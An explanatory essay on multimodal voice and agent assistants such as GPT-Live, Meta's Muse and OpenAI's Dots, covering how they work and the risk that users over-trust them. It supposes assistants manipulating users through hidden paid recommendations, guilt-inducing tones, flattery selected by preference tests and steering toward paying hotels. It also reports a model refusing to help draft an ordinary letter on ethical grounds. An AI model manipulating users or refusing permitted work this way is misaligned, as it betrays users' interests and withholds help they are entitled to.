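# Multimodal conversational AI assistants and the risk that users trust them too much

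## How assistants that listen, see and act work, and what over-trust means

A multimodal assistant is a conversational AI program that takes in and produces speech, still images and, in some products, live video, as well as text. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT; Google's Gemini Live and ByteDance's Doubao are similar. Each is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly, and so to answer questions. Over the past few years, the makers have added voices, camera input and memory of past conversations, and have begun letting the assistants book, buy and send things for users. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

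Critics worry that people will trust such assistants too much, accepting wrong answers or letting the assistant steer what they buy and believe. The companies see the assistants as a more natural way to use a computer, and some sceptics think the worry is overblown. The disagreement is partly about how the systems work and partly about what "too much trust" means, which is harder to define than it sounds.

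The following exchange is adapted from examples in OpenAI's developer guide to GPT-Live, the voice system that has run ChatGPT's spoken conversations since July 2026. A woman asks the assistant on her phone for a dentist's appointment on Friday. The assistant says it will look. While it is still speaking, she remembers that she works on Fridays and interrupts to change the day to Thursday. The assistant says "Got it" and asks whether she would prefer the morning or the afternoon. A request for approval appears on her screen, she taps it, and a little later the assistant tells her that she has an appointment on Thursday at two.

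At least two models share that work. The voice model listens and talks. A second model, which OpenAI calls the backend, searches the clinic's free slots and books the appointment without the woman hearing it. OpenAI calls it "delegation" when the voice model passes a job to the backend. Both models run inside ordinary software, the application, which checks what the assistant may do, asks the user to confirm where necessary, and records progress. Because the woman hears only one voice, she could easily think she dealt with a single program.

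### From the cascade to full-duplex speech

The first ChatGPT Voice was a cascade of three models run in sequence. A speech-to-text model transcribed the user's words, a large language model wrote a reply to the transcript, and a text-to-speech model read the reply aloud. Each stage waited for the one before, so the delays added up. OpenAI now calls the results slow and stilted.

The early cascaded system lost information when it transcribed the user's speech. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists tone of voice, emotion and background noise as what was lost. Someone who said "I'm fine" through tears and someone who said it laughing produced the same transcript, and the language model received only that. The model's reply was also plain text, so the system could not laugh, sing or sound moved. The cascade's advantage was that it could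 use any text model, including the most capable one available. ChatGPT still offers a version of it under the name Standard.

In May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, which replaced the chain with a single model. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked this way, taking in and producing sound directly. Without a transcript in between, the model at least receives the sound of crying, and it replies faster because there are no handoffs between models. The timing was still crude, though, because the model used silence to judge when the user had finished speaking. If it treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn, it will interrupt anyone who pauses to remember a date, but if it waits two seconds, every reply feels slow. No setting avoids both problems, and background noise can cause errors with either. In the dentist exchange, a pause after "Friday" while the woman thought about her work schedule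 would have looked exactly like the end of her request.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026, is full-duplex, which means it can listen and speak at the same time. The term comes from telephone engineering, and *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains it by contrasting a telephone with a walkie-talkie. The model takes in sound continuously and chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt, or call a tool such as web search. It can also produce a backchannel, a short "mhmm" or "yeah" that signals attention without taking the turn.

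The model can therefore weigh silence together with the words and tone, instead of treating it as a trigger. The pauses after "on Friday, no, wait" and "thanks, that's all" may be equally long, but the model can treat them differently. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the announcement that opened the model to outside developers in September, attributes the improvement to having one model reason over incoming and outgoing audio at once, whereas a chain of models loses timing at every handoff.

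OpenAI has not made public how the model makes its choices internally. When the model launched in July, the company disclosed neither the details of its architecture nor its training data, and it gave no measurements of delay. In September it reported that the assistant starts replying much sooner after the user finishes than its previous voice model for developers did. Full-duplex speech models existed before this product. In 2024 the research lab Kyutai released Moshi, which it billed as the first full-duplex spoken language model to run in real time. The chip company Nvidia built its open model PersonaPlex on top of Moshi. 吕 reports that ByteDance's Doubao also runs on a full-duplex model made for speech.

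When OpenAI had people compare matched conversations of five to ten minutes, they preferred GPT-Live-1, the larger of the two versions, to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time. The language-teaching company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems had. On Full Duplex Bench, which tests pauses, interruptions and backchannels, OpenAI reports a gain of 30 percentage points over its previous voice model for developers. All of these figures come from OpenAI or its customers, and the July comparisons are only with the system's own predecessor. The direction of the results is easy to believe, since the design is meant to reduce interruptions. The size of Speak's drop is less certain because OpenAI gives neither a sample size nor a method for it.

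The fault has not gone away. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* warns that the assistant may still cut in after a long pause or a burst of noise, even when the user has asked it to wait. It can also answer people who are talking to each other.

### A second model behind the voice

A full-duplex speech model must choose what to do many times a second, so it cannot pause for a minute to work through a hard question. On its own, a fast voice model risks having good timing but poor reasoning, the reverse of the cascade. OpenAI addressed this by splitting the job.

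When a request needs a search, longer reasoning or some action, GPT-Live passes it to a backend model. At launch this was GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's leading text model, and OpenAI switches to newer models as they appear. Developers who build their own products on GPT-Live can choose the backend, such as a cheap model for order updates and a stronger one for complicated complaints. In the simpler of two set-ups, OpenAI's system gives the backend the context of the conversation. In the other, the developer's own software builds the request from a running transcript. GPT-Live keeps talking while the backend reasons and calls its tools.

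The backend sends results to the voice model through two channels, one spoken and one silent. The voice model tells the user about results from the spoken channel, such as "your appointment is confirmed." It does not announce results from the silent channel, such as "Checking Thursday availability, nothing booked yet," but can use them if the user asks. OpenAI has trained the voice model to paraphrase spoken results, so the woman hears its wording of what the backend sent.

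Where a developer's software works from transcripts, the part of the system that does the hardest reasoning receives the words without the tone, much as in the cascade, and OpenAI warns developers that the transcripts may contain mistakes. If the woman interrupts the assistant by saying "stop", the speech breaks off but the work in the background continues, and the application must either finish or cancel it. She may well believe that she has cancelled the Friday booking when she has only silenced the voice. OpenAI tells developers that the assistant should report a cancellation only after confirming that it succeeded, and a booking only once it has gone through. Whether "you're booked" is true therefore depends on how carefully the developer wrote the application, and the user can't judge that by listening.

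On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the scores were 75.2% and 0.7%. These scores cannot isolate the effect of delegation, because they compare a new voice model backed by GPT-5.5 with an old model working alone. But the gains are largest on the tasks that GPT-Live hands over, as would be expected if the backend accounted for most of the improvement.

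The older Advanced Voice Mode spoke fluently and pleasantly but got more than half of those science questions wrong. Fluency and knowledge come from different parts of such a system, so an engineer can improve one without changing the other. Even now, GPT-Live-1 uses the same voice whether the user chooses instant answers or one of two slower settings that give the backend more processing time.

Other companies had tried similar divisions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni has a "thinker" that writes text and a "talker" that speaks, trained together as one system, and Thinking Machines Lab paired a model for live interaction with a reasoner in the background. OpenAI's contribution was mostly to make the combination available to a very large number of people.

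### Sight, memory and permission to act

Camera input gives the model a stream of pictures alongside the sound, so a user can ask "what's wrong with this plant?" without describing it. In an early example, OpenAI added live video to Advanced Voice Mode in December 2024. In *OpenAI*, a blog note from that week, Willison describes introducing his chickens to ChatGPT by name through his phone's camera. The assistant could then identify each of them later in the same conversation. To do this, it had to match the spoken names to the pictures of the birds and retain those matches.

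GPT-Live launched without this ability. OpenAI said in July that it was working to add video and screen sharing soon, but it had not done so as of late November 2026. On its help page, OpenAI tells users who want to show the assistant something live to switch back to Advanced in the phone app. OpenAI's developer specification, *GPT-Live 1*, lists audio and text as supported and images and video as unsupported. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) that the successor, GPT-Live-1.1, has the same limit and that a separate model has to process any images. Users can still attach a photograph to a spoken ChatGPT conversation, but they can't show GPT-Live a continuous view through the camera.

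Google took the opposite approach with Gemini Live, which runs on a single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. The model handles audio, video, images and text with one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and Gemini Live offers both camera and screen sharing. But Rao (2026), in *ChatGPT Voice can now supercharge your desktop tasks*, noted in July that Gemini Live could not yet talk, listen and coordinate tasks at the same time. So, at least in the summer of 2026, users had to weigh Gemini Live's ability to see against ChatGPT Voice's better timing and ability to handle more tasks in the background.

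A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so lasting memory depends on software that adds past information to the model's input. For example, an assistant can bring up a user's bad knee from last month because software has put a note about the knee in its input. OpenAI lets developers supply earlier text when a voice session starts, up to 128 messages and 8,192 tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, and 8,192 tokens are roughly six thousand English words. That is very little for a year of daily conversation, so a person or program must choose what to include.

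Memory in this sense differs from what the company stores. OpenAI keeps audio clips from Live conversations in ChatGPT for 30 days, alongside a transcript in the user's chat history, and does not train on the clips unless the user agrees to share them. Deleting a chat also schedules its clips for deletion, with exceptions for security, safety and legal reasons. A user might reasonably care about both what the assistant can bring up and what the company holds, and the settings for one do not control the other.

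Permission to act came last, and it came quickly. An assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering is called an agent. In July 2026 OpenAI brought GPT-Live to its desktop apps, where users can start tasks by voice and ask about their progress. On 23 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), spoken conversations gained access to plugins (connections to other services, such as a mailbox or a calendar) and to a mode in which the assistant writes documents or works in a web browser. If the user hangs up during such a job, it can continue in text. Six days later, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that stay on between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. Since late October, some American subscribers have been able to exchange text messages with their dot, which can write first and uses the same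 memory as in the app.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for the launch, states that the GPT-Live voice models lack broad access to tools of their own and cannot run code. The assistant's ability to act depends on the backend and the accounts the user has connected. When an action in ChatGPT needs approval on the web or a phone, the user must tap a request on the screen; a spoken yes does not count. OpenAI's help page does not explain this rule, but a system that can mishear, and that sometimes answers people who are talking to each other, should probably not take a "yes" from across the room as consent to a payment. The tap also interrupts the conversation and makes the user look at what she is agreeing to.

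### Trust, reliance and over-trust

Trust here means a user's willingness to depend on an assistant when a mistake or betrayal would do some harm. Reliance means acting on the assistant's output. They often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The woman relies on the assistant when she turns up at the dentist's on Thursday. She might do so despite deep misgivings because the clinic no longer answers its telephone. Her brother might trust the same assistant a great deal but never use it for anything that matters.

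The phrase "a mistake or a betrayal" combines two separate questions. One is about competence, such as whether the assistant got the day right and can tell a good dentist from a bad one. The other is about loyalty, meaning whose interests the assistant serves. If the clinic paid for referrals, the assistant could book the appointment flawlessly and still send her to the wrong place. A financial adviser can pose the same problem by understanding the products perfectly but earning a commission on one of them.

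Competence is easier to check than loyalty because many questions have answers people can look up. A disloyal assistant could pass almost any such test if it were wrong only on the few matters where somebody profits from the error. A long record of good answers is therefore decent evidence of competence but rather weak evidence of loyalty.

Psychologists make a related distinction between two kinds of trust. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), a study of financial advice from chatbots, separates cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of ability and reliability, from affective trust, which grows out of warmth and the sense that the other party cares. Cognitive trust corresponds fairly well to trust in competence. Affective trust corresponds less well to trust in loyalty, because it describes where the user's confidence comes from, while loyalty is a fact about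 the assistant and the company behind it. A kind voice can increase affective trust without making the assistant any more loyal, and even a curt assistant might act entirely in the user's interest.

Users over-trust an assistant when they trust it more than its competence, or its loyalty to their interests, justifies. Reani and colleagues cite earlier work in which people followed an AI's advice even when it conflicted with other information they had or with their own judgement. Such behaviour isn't always over-trust, since going against one's own judgement can be sensible if the adviser knows better.

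In an invented example, an assistant advises a user on 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and is right on 80 of them. The user follows the advice 95 times and chooses the other answer five times. The 15-point gap between how often she follows the advice and how often it is right does not necessarily mean she over-trusts the assistant.

The gap between how often the user follows the advice (95%) and how often it is right (80%) does not show that she trusts the assistant too much. Suppose she cannot tell good advice from bad. If she always follows it, she is right on 80 of 100 questions. If she instead follows a random 80% of the advice to match the assistant's accuracy, she is right on 64 of the questions where she follows it (80% of 80) and 4 of those where she rejects it (20% of 20). That makes 68 in all, twelve fewer than if she always followed. In general, if the advice is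 right with probability *p* and she follows it with probability *f*, regardless of whether it is right, her chance of a correct answer is *pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Whenever *p* is above one half, that chance rises with *f*. A user with no information of her own should therefore follow the advice every time, and at 95% this user, if anything, follows it slightly too rarely.

What matters is which five pieces of advice she turns down.

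| Advice the user rejects | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers | 80 | 15 | 85 |
| Five at random (on average, four right and one wrong) | 76 | 19 | 77 |
| Five right answers | 75 | 20 | 75 |

All three rows are consistent with the same two figures. In the first row, the user is good at spotting the assistant's errors and does better than the assistant alone, while in the last row she disagrees with it only when it is right.

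We also need to know how she would have done without help. If she would have got 60 right, she is well ahead with the assistant even in the worst row. If she would have got 90, she is behind even in the best row, by at least five correct answers. In that case there is a real argument that she relies on the assistant too much, but it is not conclusive, since the help may have saved her hours that she values more than those answers.

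Whether a user should check an answer also depends on the stakes. If one answer in five is wrong, checking is worthwhile when a fifth of the harm an error would do outweighs the effort of the check (assuming the check catches every error). That is rarely true for a choice of film and nearly always true for the dose of a medicine, so a user who checks neither is sensible about the film and reckless about the dose, although her rate of reliance is the same for both. It also matters whether the 20 errors cluster. If most of them concern medicines, and the user has had fair warning of that, her overall reliance rate of 95% doesn't show how often she relies on the answers most likely to be wrong.

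All of this describes what the user does. Measuring her trust also requires asking her how often she expects the assistant to be right. If she says about four times in five, she has judged its competence correctly, and her 95% is a reasonable bet. If she says practically always, she over-trusts it, even though her behaviour is identical. The difference will show when the stakes rise and she sees no reason to check. None of these figures measures the assistant's loyalty, because its accuracy is 80% whether its twenty errors are scattered at random or all favour the same shop.

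### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance through deception, a hidden aim or emotional pressure. Much manipulation is persuasion, but some involves hardly any communication, as when a company puts the app button it wants people to press where their thumbs will land.

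In the dentist example, whether the assistant manipulates the woman doesn't depend on whether its statements are true. If it points out that one clinic is closer and cheaper, and both facts are true and matter to her, it persuades her and she has no reason to object. If it recommends the clinic because the clinic pays for the recommendation, and doesn't tell her so, it manipulates her even if everything it says about distance and price is accurate. It also manipulates her if it says in a hurt tone that it went to a lot of trouble to find the appointment, because it is using her guilt, which is irrelevant to her dental care. If it recommends a bad clinic because it misread the reviews, it has made a mistake but hasn't manipulated her.

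A rough test is to ask whether the influence would still work if the user knew how it worked. A user who learns why the assistant mentioned a clinic can still choose it for being closer and cheaper, but a paid recommendation would probably lose its force. The test is imperfect because flattery, for example, can still work on people who know it is flattery.

A harder question is whether manipulation requires intent. Between people, the word usually implies it, but with an assistant it may be impossible to find anyone who intended anything. If developers train a model on users' approval, and users happen to approve of a wounded tone, the model may learn that tone without anyone at the company wanting it. This would be an accident of training if manipulation required intent, but the definition above looks at how the influence works on the user, so it counts as manipulation even if nobody planned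 it. That definition suits assistants better, because users need the same protection whether or not anyone intended the influence.

Manipulation is also harder to show than persuasion, which an experiment can show by finding that people change their minds after talking to an assistant. To show manipulation, researchers would also need to know whether the assistant gave people reasons they could have weighed for themselves or influenced them in a way they would have objected to had they noticed.

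## Why companies want an assistant that feels like a conversation partner

OpenAI and Meta both present their assistants' likeness to a person mainly as a convenience. When OpenAI released GPT-Live in July 2026, it said it wanted working with AI to feel "as fluid and responsive as working with another person." Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says users have nothing to learn, because talking to its assistant, Muse, works just like messaging another person.

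### Speech, a shared view and acting unasked

Most people can speak faster than they can type on a phone, and they can do it while cooking or walking. OpenAI reports that people use ChatGPT's voice features for hands-free help, language practice and bedtime stories, or just to chat on the way to work. Speech mostly makes asking easier, so it works best when the request is long and rambling and the answer is short. Listening is usually slower than reading, and a listener can't skim, so eight flight times are easier to compare on a screen than by ear. OpenAI has partly addressed this by having ChatGPT show weather, share prices and sports results on screen during a spoken conversation.

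A camera also saves users the effort of describing what they see. Someone with a leaking tap may not know the name of the part that leaks, which makes her question hard to type. If the assistant can see the tap, she can point and ask, "What's this bit?" Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this case in September for the Muse Charm, a small handheld device. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta debuts "Muse Charm," bringing viral assistant to keychain* that he told the audience it would be "by far the fastest way to talk to your Muse" and show it what is going on around them, for anyone not wearing smart glasses.

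Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, argued in 2025 that an assistant should also act without being asked. Chat let people with no technical skill use AI, Simo wrote in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, but they still had to give specific instructions and understand what AI could do. Those who didn't know what to ask for got less out of it. To address this, OpenAI introduced Pulse that September, a ChatGPT feature that uses past conversations to start new ones. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) quotes Simo's promise to give everyone the support "that only the wealthiest have been able to afford", and adds that some people will not want a chatbot that starts conversations or uses its memory of old chats.

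Simo's comparison with a rich person's assistant aptly shows both the appeal and the risk of a software assistant. A human assistant who knows her employer's diary, family and tastes can arrange a trip from one sentence. Her employer pays her and could dismiss her for taking money from the hotel, but a software assistant can have the same information about its user while somebody else pays for it.

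These arguments justify giving an assistant a microphone, a camera and a memory. They are much weaker reasons for a name, a face or a charming manner, since an assistant with a flat voice could identify the tap just as well. Some humanlike touches do have a practical use, such as an "mhmm" that shows the assistant is still listening. Companies add the others to make the assistant feel familiar. Meta's *4 principles for designing AI products* describes AI features that are new but "designed to feel familiar", and treats building trust as a design aim in its own right. In one example, Meta AI, the company's earlier assistant, asks users for feedback both to win their trust and to improve its answers. Asking can win trust without improving the answers, because users may feel heard even if no one acts on what they say.

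The convenience matters most to people who cannot easily use a screen. A blind person can hold a tin in front of a phone and hear what is in it, and a mechanic with oily hands can ask for a torque setting without stopping to wash. The benefit to blind users is plausible, but neither OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Live nor Meta's announcement of Muse mentions them or measures what they gain. A blind user who doubts the assistant's reading of a medicine box may also need a second assistant or another person to check it, while a sighted user can look at the box. She therefore depends more on the first answer being right.

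According to *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), Meta plans a feature that would turn its smart glasses into an over-the-counter hearing aid for people who perceive a mild to moderate hearing loss, and the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared it.

### Muse, Dots and a speaker with moving parts

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. It is an agent with its own computer in Meta's cloud, where it opens a browser, fills in forms and keeps working after the user closes the app. In Meta's examples, Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list, suggest a menu for a dinner party, and recall friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Users can name their agent, create an avatar for it and change how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*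 (2026).

A separate program, Sentinel, controls what Muse does on the internet by allowing each action, blocking it or asking the user. Meta's executives told Axios they did not want it to ask about everything, because people who have to approve every small step begin to approve by reflex. Muse therefore asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorized. That seems sensible, but it means the product works smoothly only if users let some actions pass unchecked.

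On 23 September, at its Connect conference, Meta announced live video chat for Muse, real-time spoken conversation with a choice of voices, and an email address for each agent. Executives demonstrated it with a mascot that looked like a plush toy. The Muse Charm shows a version of that mascot on its small touchscreen. Meta took the first orders on 1 December and launched the device in the United States two days later at $299 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Muse Charm launches in the US*). The owner presses a button on the side and talks, and voice is the main control, according to the MacRumors report quoted in Tsai's *Muse Charm* (2026). The Charm also has two cameras and its own 5G connection (GadgetBond, 2026, *Meta launches Muse Charm, a $299 pocket AI companion*).

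In *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*, Bell (2026) calls the device "Tamagotchi-like", after the 1990s electronic pets that owners had to feed. The comparison fits because Meta wants people to carry the device everywhere and, judging by the mascot, to be fond of it. Meta also plans to bring Muse to its smart glasses, but in late September it gave the date only as "in the coming months".

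OpenAI's Dots, agents that keep running between conversations, do much the same work with less of a character. When they launched on 29 September, OpenAI called them "an extension of you". *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called them "the real deal version of AI we've always imagined" and cited the AI assistants people have seen in films for years. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because an extension of the user would have no separate interests to worry about, and the assistants in films are characters whom the heroes trust, sometimes unwisely.

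At first, only Pro, Business and Enterprise customers could use Dots, with one dot each. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's and Meta's agents both need a lot of private information to be useful. They can access emails, logins and calendar events, among other things (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

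In July 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the project, reported that OpenAI was developing a portable speaker with Jony Ive, the designer whose hardware start-up it had bought for $6.5 billion. OpenAI had not announced the speaker when the reports appeared. According to *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's details, the device has a camera, other sensors and a rechargeable battery, and uses emails and other personal information to build a picture of its owner. It also has mechanical parts that move by themselves, which the engineers intend to make it seem alive. In late September Fried still described Meta as the first large technology company to unveil plans for this kind of device.

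If the report is accurate, the moving parts are the clearest case of humanlike design with little practical purpose, since a light could show that the speaker is listening. ChatGPT also currently makes users approve certain actions by tapping a screen, which the speaker lacks. Its owner will have to approve purchases on a phone unless OpenAI changes that rule to allow spoken consent, which the device could mishear.

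Adoption has been fast, though the published figures count different things. Zuckerberg told analysts on a call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October, six weeks after the launch (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Some of them may have tried Muse only once. OpenAI's July figure of 150 million people a week counts active users, but it includes dictation, in which a person speaks and the assistant may answer only in writing. It is therefore unclear how many people regularly hold spoken conversations with ChatGPT.

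### What a ten-minute preference test rewards

OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode in conversations of five to ten minutes. It asked which they preferred overall and how the two differed in turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a voice assistant is pleasant to talk to, which earlier ones often were not.

Such a test favors qualities that a user can notice in ten minutes. Users will notice if the assistant cuts them off, but they won't notice a wrong date unless they already know the right one. Suppose a user asks two versions whether she can take two medicines together. One immediately says it's fine, while the other hesitates and suggests asking a pharmacist. She may find the first conversation smoother and vote for that version before learning whether its answer was right.

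OpenAI does test accuracy separately, on science questions, web searches and simulated calls to a telecoms helpline. But the results in its announcement don't show whether the better manner made people more likely to believe a wrong answer. Ten minutes is also too short for a habit to form. OpenAI partly acknowledges this, since it has started longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance (dependence on the assistant for comfort or company that harms the user or displaces other people).

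GPT-Live also had a large advantage regardless of its personality, because it was compared with Advanced Voice Mode, which was prone to interrupting. People might have preferred GPT-Live for its timing alone, or partly for its warmth. Comparing two versions with identical timing, one warm and one plain, could show whether warmth mattered.

Small preferences can also add up. Suppose a slightly more flattering tone wins 52% of comparisons. Few listeners would notice the difference, but a company could detect it by running enough comparisons. The standard error of a proportion near one half is about 0.5/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons, so about 5,000 would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the two-point edge. If it always kept the winning version, it would then keep the flattery, and it could repeat the process with the next small change. OpenAI hasn't said that it picks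 its voices this way, and it tests for harms as well as preferences. Relying on preference tests alone is dangerous because they don't show when the changes have gone too far.

The measure for agents is closer to what users need. In November OpenAI introduced LifeVal, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks such as finding and booking a class, ordering groceries or unsubscribing from mailing lists. An agent that is pleasant to talk to but doesn't complete the task fails. But completing the task is only part of serving the user well. Unless the test also compares prices, an agent could get a perfect score while buying every item from the more expensive of two shops.

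### Who pays for the assistant

Muse is free for most purposes, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the vast majority of users should manage on the free tier and that the paid plans help cover computing costs. OpenAI includes Dots in its paid ChatGPT plans.

A flat monthly fee suits users better than it might seem, because it gives the company little reason to keep them talking. Each extra minute of conversation uses computing power the company has to pay for and brings in no revenue, whereas on a platform funded by advertising it usually brings in money. A subscription company still wants its customers to stay, and it can keep them by doing good work or by making them feel that leaving would mean losing a friend. It also has a reason to cut costs where they can't see it. In November OpenAI began to route some of the work that Dots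 do to models cheaper than its best one. OpenAI says its newest models handle demanding tasks better with less computation, in which case users lose nothing. But if a cheaper model did a particular job worse, the user would have a hard time telling.

This matters because money is tight. OpenAI projects that it will burn $45 billion this year, according to a report in The Information that Forlini cites. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reports that Meta's capital spending was $31.08 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which left free cash flow of $784 million. Zuckerberg wants Muse to use computing power ten times as efficiently within a year and hopes for large profits within several years, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

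He also expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps, Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Meta took in $64.60 billion in the third quarter and had 3.64 billion daily users, or about $17.75 per daily user. A $20 monthly plan brings in $60 a quarter. If subscriptions were Muse's only income, roughly 30% of its users would have to pay for that plan to match the apps' revenue per user, or about 6% for the $100 plan. Advertisers generally pay more to reach Americans than the worldwide average, so a product sold in North America would probably need an even larger share of paying users. Subscriptions could conceivably bring in that much, but not easily if the vast majority of users have no need to pay.

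Commerce is the obvious way to fill the gap. Muse carries no advertising, and Meta promises not to pass users' conversations, or the data on their agents' computers, to its advertising systems. But Wang said Meta was exploring commerce as a source of revenue, and by late September its retail partners included Walmart, Best Buy, Gap, Sephora and Wayfair. The Charm was an early example of this kind of selling, since buyers had to ask Muse to buy it for them.

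An agent that shops could be very good for its user. Meta says that Muse can get more for a used car or lower a bill. Investors seem to take the threat to sellers seriously, and Fried reported that they sold shares because they feared agents would weaken customers' attachment to brands. Whether users benefit depends on how the agent's maker earns money from purchases. If Meta took the same fee on every purchase, it would gain when Muse bought more but have no reason to favour one shop. If some shops paid more than others, Meta's interests could conflict with the user's at every purchase, as with the clinic that pays for referrals. Even without such payments, the choice of shops is skewed because Amazon does not allow Muse on its site. A user who asks for the cheapest kettle needs to know that she may get the cheapest one outside Amazon.

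Meta may train its models on a user's interactions with Muse unless she opts out. It can also access her data when it needs to operate, secure or support the service, according to The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition*. In September, Meta promised a stricter version by the end of the year, in which only the user would hold the encryption key.

### Zuckerberg's case for personal superintelligence

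Zuckerberg set out the political case for such products in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. He defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human abilities, and personal superintelligence as an agent with those abilities that works "24/7 on your behalf". He describes his own agent watching him train and giving feedback, and planning recipes for him to bake with his daughter.

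He argues that because people want different things, no single AI system, however well-meaning, could serve them all, and whoever controlled it would have to put some people's values above others'. He concludes that everyone should have their own agent and that the agents should keep one another in check. For example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but he argues that if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when the richer side can often buy better representation.

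Alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the right goals, then means making each agent share its user's goals instead of the company's. Zuckerberg argues that people will not hand sensitive tasks to an agent they distrust, and that they will distrust one that acts against their interests. So if billions of people come to use and scrutinize personal agents, he concludes, the problem of aligning them with individuals will have been solved.

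Parts of this argument are persuasive. A company that decides centrally what its assistant will help with does impose its own values. Zuckerberg gives the example of a model that refused to help draft a letter to parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. Wide access is also fairer than limiting the best assistants to people who could already afford human ones.

Wide adoption is weak evidence that an assistant is aligned with its users' interests, because users can respond only to faults they detect. If Muse keeps booking the wrong flight, people will stop using it. If it books the right flight but occasionally steers them to the hotel that pays most, they have no reason to stop, because each of them sees only a good trip. Mass use shows that people trust a product, but not whether that trust is justified. Meta's apps have billions of daily users, yet in August the company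 agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by 48 states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. The settlement doesn't prove the claims, but few people would take Instagram's popularity as proof that it serves its users' interests.

Zuckerberg could answer that he wrote "scrutinizing" as well as "using". Journalists, rivals and regulators can run thousands of test purchases and find a bias that no single customer would notice. That is a fair answer, but it depends on outside testing, which popularity does not guarantee. Meta shows each user a record of everything her Muse has done and plans to do. This would help her spot an unauthorized payment, but it would help less in working out why Muse chose one hotel over another.

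Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, disputes the claim about power in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026). He accepts that a single central superintelligence would be dangerous and that an agent available at all hours can be a lifeline for isolated people. But he argues that equal access to an agent does not give people equal power, because the companies that own the data centres still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* similarly argues that users may get an agent free and still be unable to inspect it or take it to another company. Zuckerberg proposes to auction extra computing power, which would give more of it to those who can pay more.

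Zuckerberg's example of lawyers shows why this objection matters. Giving everyone a superintelligent lawyer makes a trial fairer if each lawyer works only for the client. If one firm supplied the lawyers on both sides of most cases, set their instructions and could change them overnight, the clients would be evenly matched but would all depend on that firm. Zuckerberg answers partly that several laboratories should compete, and partly that Meta will release some models openly and build a private mode that even its own staff cannot see into. Competition helps if users can leave without losing the memory that makes their agent useful. The private mode would protect their secrets, but Meta would still write the software that decides what to recommend.

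PPC Land found that Zuckerberg's essay uses "balance of power" 23 times and never uses "advertising", although advertising brings Meta $59.36 billion a quarter. The omission doesn't refute his argument, but that argument depends on agents serving only their users. He wrote at length about governments and rival laboratories without discussing how the business that pays for Meta's agents might lead them to serve other interests.

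## The argument that human-like design wins trust it has not earned

In *ELIZA* (1966), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a program of the same name that held typed conversations in English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, made it reply roughly as a Rogerian psychotherapist would, mostly by inviting the user to say more. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and rearranged the sentence around it. For example, one rule could turn "I am" followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words, regardless of their meaning.

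When ELIZA found no keyword in a user's sentence, it printed an empty reply such as "Please go on" or, sometimes, a reworded copy of an earlier sentence. It stored these copies when the keyword in a sentence was "my". A user who had typed "my boss hates me" might later read "Earlier you said your boss hates you". The reply that looked most like close attention therefore appeared when the program had found no keyword in what the user had just typed.

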